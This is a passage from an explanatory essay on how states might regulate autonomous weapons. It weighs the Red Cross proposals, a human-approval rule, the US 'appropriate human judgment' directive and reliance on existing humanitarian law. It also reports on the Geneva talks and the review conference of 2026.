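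The limits on place and time work by reducing how much can change after the user last looked. Suppose he checks an area before activating the weapon, and 20 civilians an hour then enter each square kilometre of it. If the weapon may search $A$ square kilometres for $t$ hours, the number of civilians who arrive unseen is

$$20 \times A \times t$$

At an invented rate of 20 people per square kilometre per hour, the total is 200 people for a weapon that searches ten square kilometres for an hour, and two for one that searches a single square kilometre for six minutes. Limits on area and duration don't help those two, so the ICRC also wants rules on supervision and on the ability to deactivate a weapon.

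Civilians may be present even when the target is military. Gisel gives the example of a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars and finds one on infrastructure that civilians also use.

The ICRC cites precedents for acting early. States banned certain exploding bullets in 1868, and later blinding lasers, before armies had used them widely. With anti-personnel mines, they tried restrictions first and then moved to a full ban. If the accounts from Ukraine are right, though, it is too late to ban autonomous weapons before their first use. The military objection is also serious, because an army that gave up trench-searching drones might face an enemy that kept them.

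### A person behind every strike

A second proposal requires a person to control each attack. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people can't meaningfully control, along with those that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility for an attack is possible only if someone had meaningful control of the weapon. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, takes a similar view of attacks on people and warns that the main victims will be those with the least power to make such weapons or defend themselves against them.

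The best reason to have a person decide is that they can use information no designer planned for. The news about the lost patrol came by radio from another battalion, and the drone crew near Bakhmut spared a Russian soldier after watching him plead. A person who gets it wrong has at least made a decision about this particular target and can be asked why.

However, "each attack" is ambiguous. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, a single decision could cover fifty strikes in an afternoon. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to each strike. It would also have to specify whether the person need only approve the strike beforehand or must remain able to stop it until impact. If prior approval is enough, an officer could satisfy the rule by approving a missile launch while the street is empty, even if a child comes out of her doorway before the missile hits.

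A rule that every strike must be stoppable until impact would outlaw artillery shells and fire-and-forget missiles, which is far more than campaigners are asking for. But if the rule covers only autonomous weapons, an army can avoid it by having an operator pick each target on a screen and letting the drone finish the attack without a communications link. The drone isn't an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone.

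This proposal also fits missile defence poorly. Gisel notes that sailors supervise a ship's defences but don't approve each shot. If twelve missiles arrived in a minute, an operator who had to approve every interception would have five seconds for each. An exception looks sensible, because there are few civilians on the high seas and the missiles have nobody on board. It would still need safeguards for friendly pilots, as the Patriot and Gettysburg cases showed.

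On land, the rule's main drawback is that jamming would stop the attacks, and its main risk is automation bias, because a person can comply without noticing anything.

### "Appropriate" human judgement

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US said that the appropriate level can vary between weapons, between types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. It added that judgement doesn't have to mean manual control, because a commander who decides where and why to release a weapon, knowing how it behaves, is also exercising judgement.

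The directive requires much of the work to be done before the battle. Engineers have to test the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon has to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before an armed service fields them.

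A flexible standard has advantages, because a drone over a trench needs a much stricter rule than would be workable for a gun defending a ship. The directive also applies to designers, who are in the best position to help in the last seconds of an attack, when an operator is too slow. A weapon can turn away from a child at that point only if designers built in the ability years earlier.

The weakness is that "appropriate" has no minimum. An official could conclude that the appropriate level of judgement for a certain drone is one decision at launch, and then nobody would have to notice a surrender at all. The department can also rewrite or waive its own policy. And the directive exempts from senior review certain supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack. Patriot and Aegis seem to be in that category, and they are the systems whose crews fired on friendly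 jets in 2003 and 2024. (The directive didn't yet exist in 2003.)

Britain uses a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that the armed forces would use autonomous weapons with this kind of involvement, as UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports. He argued that such weapons could reduce the risk to personnel and operate where an enemy is trying to keep British forces out. He also said that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, and that weapons that detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement.

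Whether Britain could relax human selection of targets depends on what counts as "involvement". If a person must choose the target, Pollard's statement rules out autonomous weapons as the ICRC defines them. If a person need only choose an area and a type of target, British forces could let weapons select individual targets without any change to the statement's wording. The second reading fits better with Pollard's description of weapons that select targets themselves. The dispute would then be about when to leave that selection to the weapon, which is much easier to justify for an anti-ship missile on the open sea than for a drone in a town.

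### Relying on existing law

Some governments, Russia most bluntly, don't think new rules are needed. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could greatly help compliance with IHL. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

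The best case for this position, which doesn't rely on Russia's record, is that the law already forbids attacks on people who have surrendered and requires precautions, whatever the weapon. Its obligations fall on states and individuals, as Al-Monitor notes in its account of the dispute, so a commander can't pass the blame to a machine. If he sends a drone that can't recognise raised hands into trenches where soldiers are likely to surrender, the law already gives grounds for holding him responsible. A treaty that banned particular designs might also block a weapon that killed fewer civilians, like the drone in Wood's command centre.

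Under this approach, the commander won't see a child appear or a fighter raise his hands in surrender, so he has to judge in advance how likely such changes are and whether the weapon could handle them. The duty to cancel an attack in Article 57(2)(b) depends on the change becoming apparent to someone, and after release there may be nobody in a position to notice it.

Holding commanders responsible afterwards requires evidence. A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its own record, and the drones in the test near Bakhmut kept none. Without a picture of the last seconds, a prosecutor couldn't show that a dead soldier had raised his hands. States that take this position seriously should therefore at least want weapons to transmit images before impact, which may be possible even under jamming. But the army would hold the recordings and might not release them.

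The ICRC answers that commanders and engineers need to know the limits in advance. A rule against using a weapon where it would break the law is correct, but it does little to help an engineer decide whether to build a drone that finds and attacks people.

### The three scenes under each proposal

The table shows how each proposal would apply to the soldier in the trench, the lost patrol and the child by the lorry. The weapon in each scene is assumed to be autonomous unless the proposal forbids that.

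| Proposal | Soldier in the trench | Lost patrol | Child by the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross bans and limits | The weapon may not target him | The weapon may not target them | The weapon may not attack a requisitioned civilian lorry, but may attack a tank in the same place |
| A person behind every strike | A pilot has about four seconds to see his hands | A gunner can act on the radio message | A person helps only if he can still divert the missile |
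| "Appropriate" judgement | Depends on what officials approved | Depends on IFF, trackers and testing | Depends on whether designers built in a way to abort |
| Existing law | The commander must foresee surrenders | The law gives little protection | The commander must foresee passers-by |

The Red Cross proposal would best protect the soldier and the patrol, but only if the weapon is autonomous. Its ban doesn't apply when a pilot picks out the soldier and the drone finishes the attack alone, which is still the main use of machine vision in Ukraine. A treaty could close this gap by requiring any weapon aimed at a person either to keep its link to the pilot or to be able to break off the attack by itself.

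Limiting autonomous weapons to attacking vehicles doesn't keep people out of danger either. A loitering munition might be allowed to attack only tanks, for example, but a tank still matches the target profile when its crew surrenders by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on the hull with their hands up. The other side could not lawfully destroy the tank until the crew had walked away. If the tank is parked in a village street, a woman walking past with her shopping is in the same danger as the child by the lorry, because the target profile describes only the tank.

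The rule mentioned earlier, of holding fire when anyone is within 30 metres of the vehicle, would help in both cases. The munition wouldn't need to distinguish a surrendering gunner from a passer-by, because it would hold fire for either. It would still fail to detect some people because of smoke and steep camera angles. The enemy could also exploit the rule by legally posting a soldier beside every tank, so an army using the rule would have to decide how many enemy tanks it was willing to spare.

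A vehicle limit also doesn't protect friendly forces in vehicles. A munition with "tank" as its target profile could hit a friendly tank, as a British tank crew did at Basra. Preventing this would require the trackers and no-fire zones described earlier. The Red Cross proposal doesn't require them because it is meant to protect civilians and people who are out of the fight.

Of the proposed rules, only the requirement that a human decide on every strike would directly help the gun crew at the tree line. But people were already operating the machine gun in that scene, so they would have complied with the rule whether or not the radio operator spoke up in time.

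### What states agreed in September 2026

The states in the Geneva talks adopted a common text on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the text characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them, requires control and human judgement, and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The text is non-binding, and the states deliberately left open what kind of instrument it might become.

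In March, states discussed a draft that proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" for weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Al-Monitor. By September, delegates were referring to "control and human judgment". The American delegate praised the paragraphs on how the two relate and why compliance with international humanitarian law depends on them.

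The wording doesn't clearly give anyone the power to stop an attack. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could mean setting a time limit and an area before launch, and nobody would need to be able to intervene after that. United Nations transcripts show that, shortly before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that one paragraph still allows a weapon to act autonomously within limits a person has already authorised. It also said that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. The ICRC had urged states in August to preserve that kind of detail.

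The ICRC had also complained that the July draft contained no ban on targeting people, and that states had removed an earlier restriction limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC was still asking for the ban after the talks ended. Austria said a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been deleted.

Governments then disagreed about the next step. The US said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply, and when a state should review a weapon again after modifying it. India worried about stigmatising new technology and hampering legitimate research, and pointed out that states face different security threats. Türkiye opposed treating the text as a step towards a treaty. Austria replied, in effect, that governments had been talking for ten years and another round wouldn't settle anything. Switzerland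 wanted a binding treaty but could accept a mixture of binding and political commitments.

France wanted further work on how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission. This matters for every proposal based on limits, because a commander who restricts a drone to one square kilometre for six minutes has little control over it if the software can extend the area or the time.

### The review conference in November

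The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, as Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Diplomats told the press that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ran until after four on Saturday morning (InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)).

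The delegates agreed on two more years of work. A group of government experts is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, possibly as a new protocol to the convention. Earlier mandates asked the experts only for elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity, pointing out that in October 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

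Britain joined the consensus, though it had previously considered existing law sufficient. According to Pollard, the experts are to consider whether the law needs any codification or development, so they could still conclude that existing law is sufficient.

Some observers and former military officers think governments should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where no single state could block a treaty. States did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the talks, because the convention includes the major military powers and a separate process might not. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol. But Russia would presumably stay out of a treaty negotiated elsewhere, and Ukraine seems unlikely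 to give up a weapon that Russia kept. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because they feel threatened by Russia.
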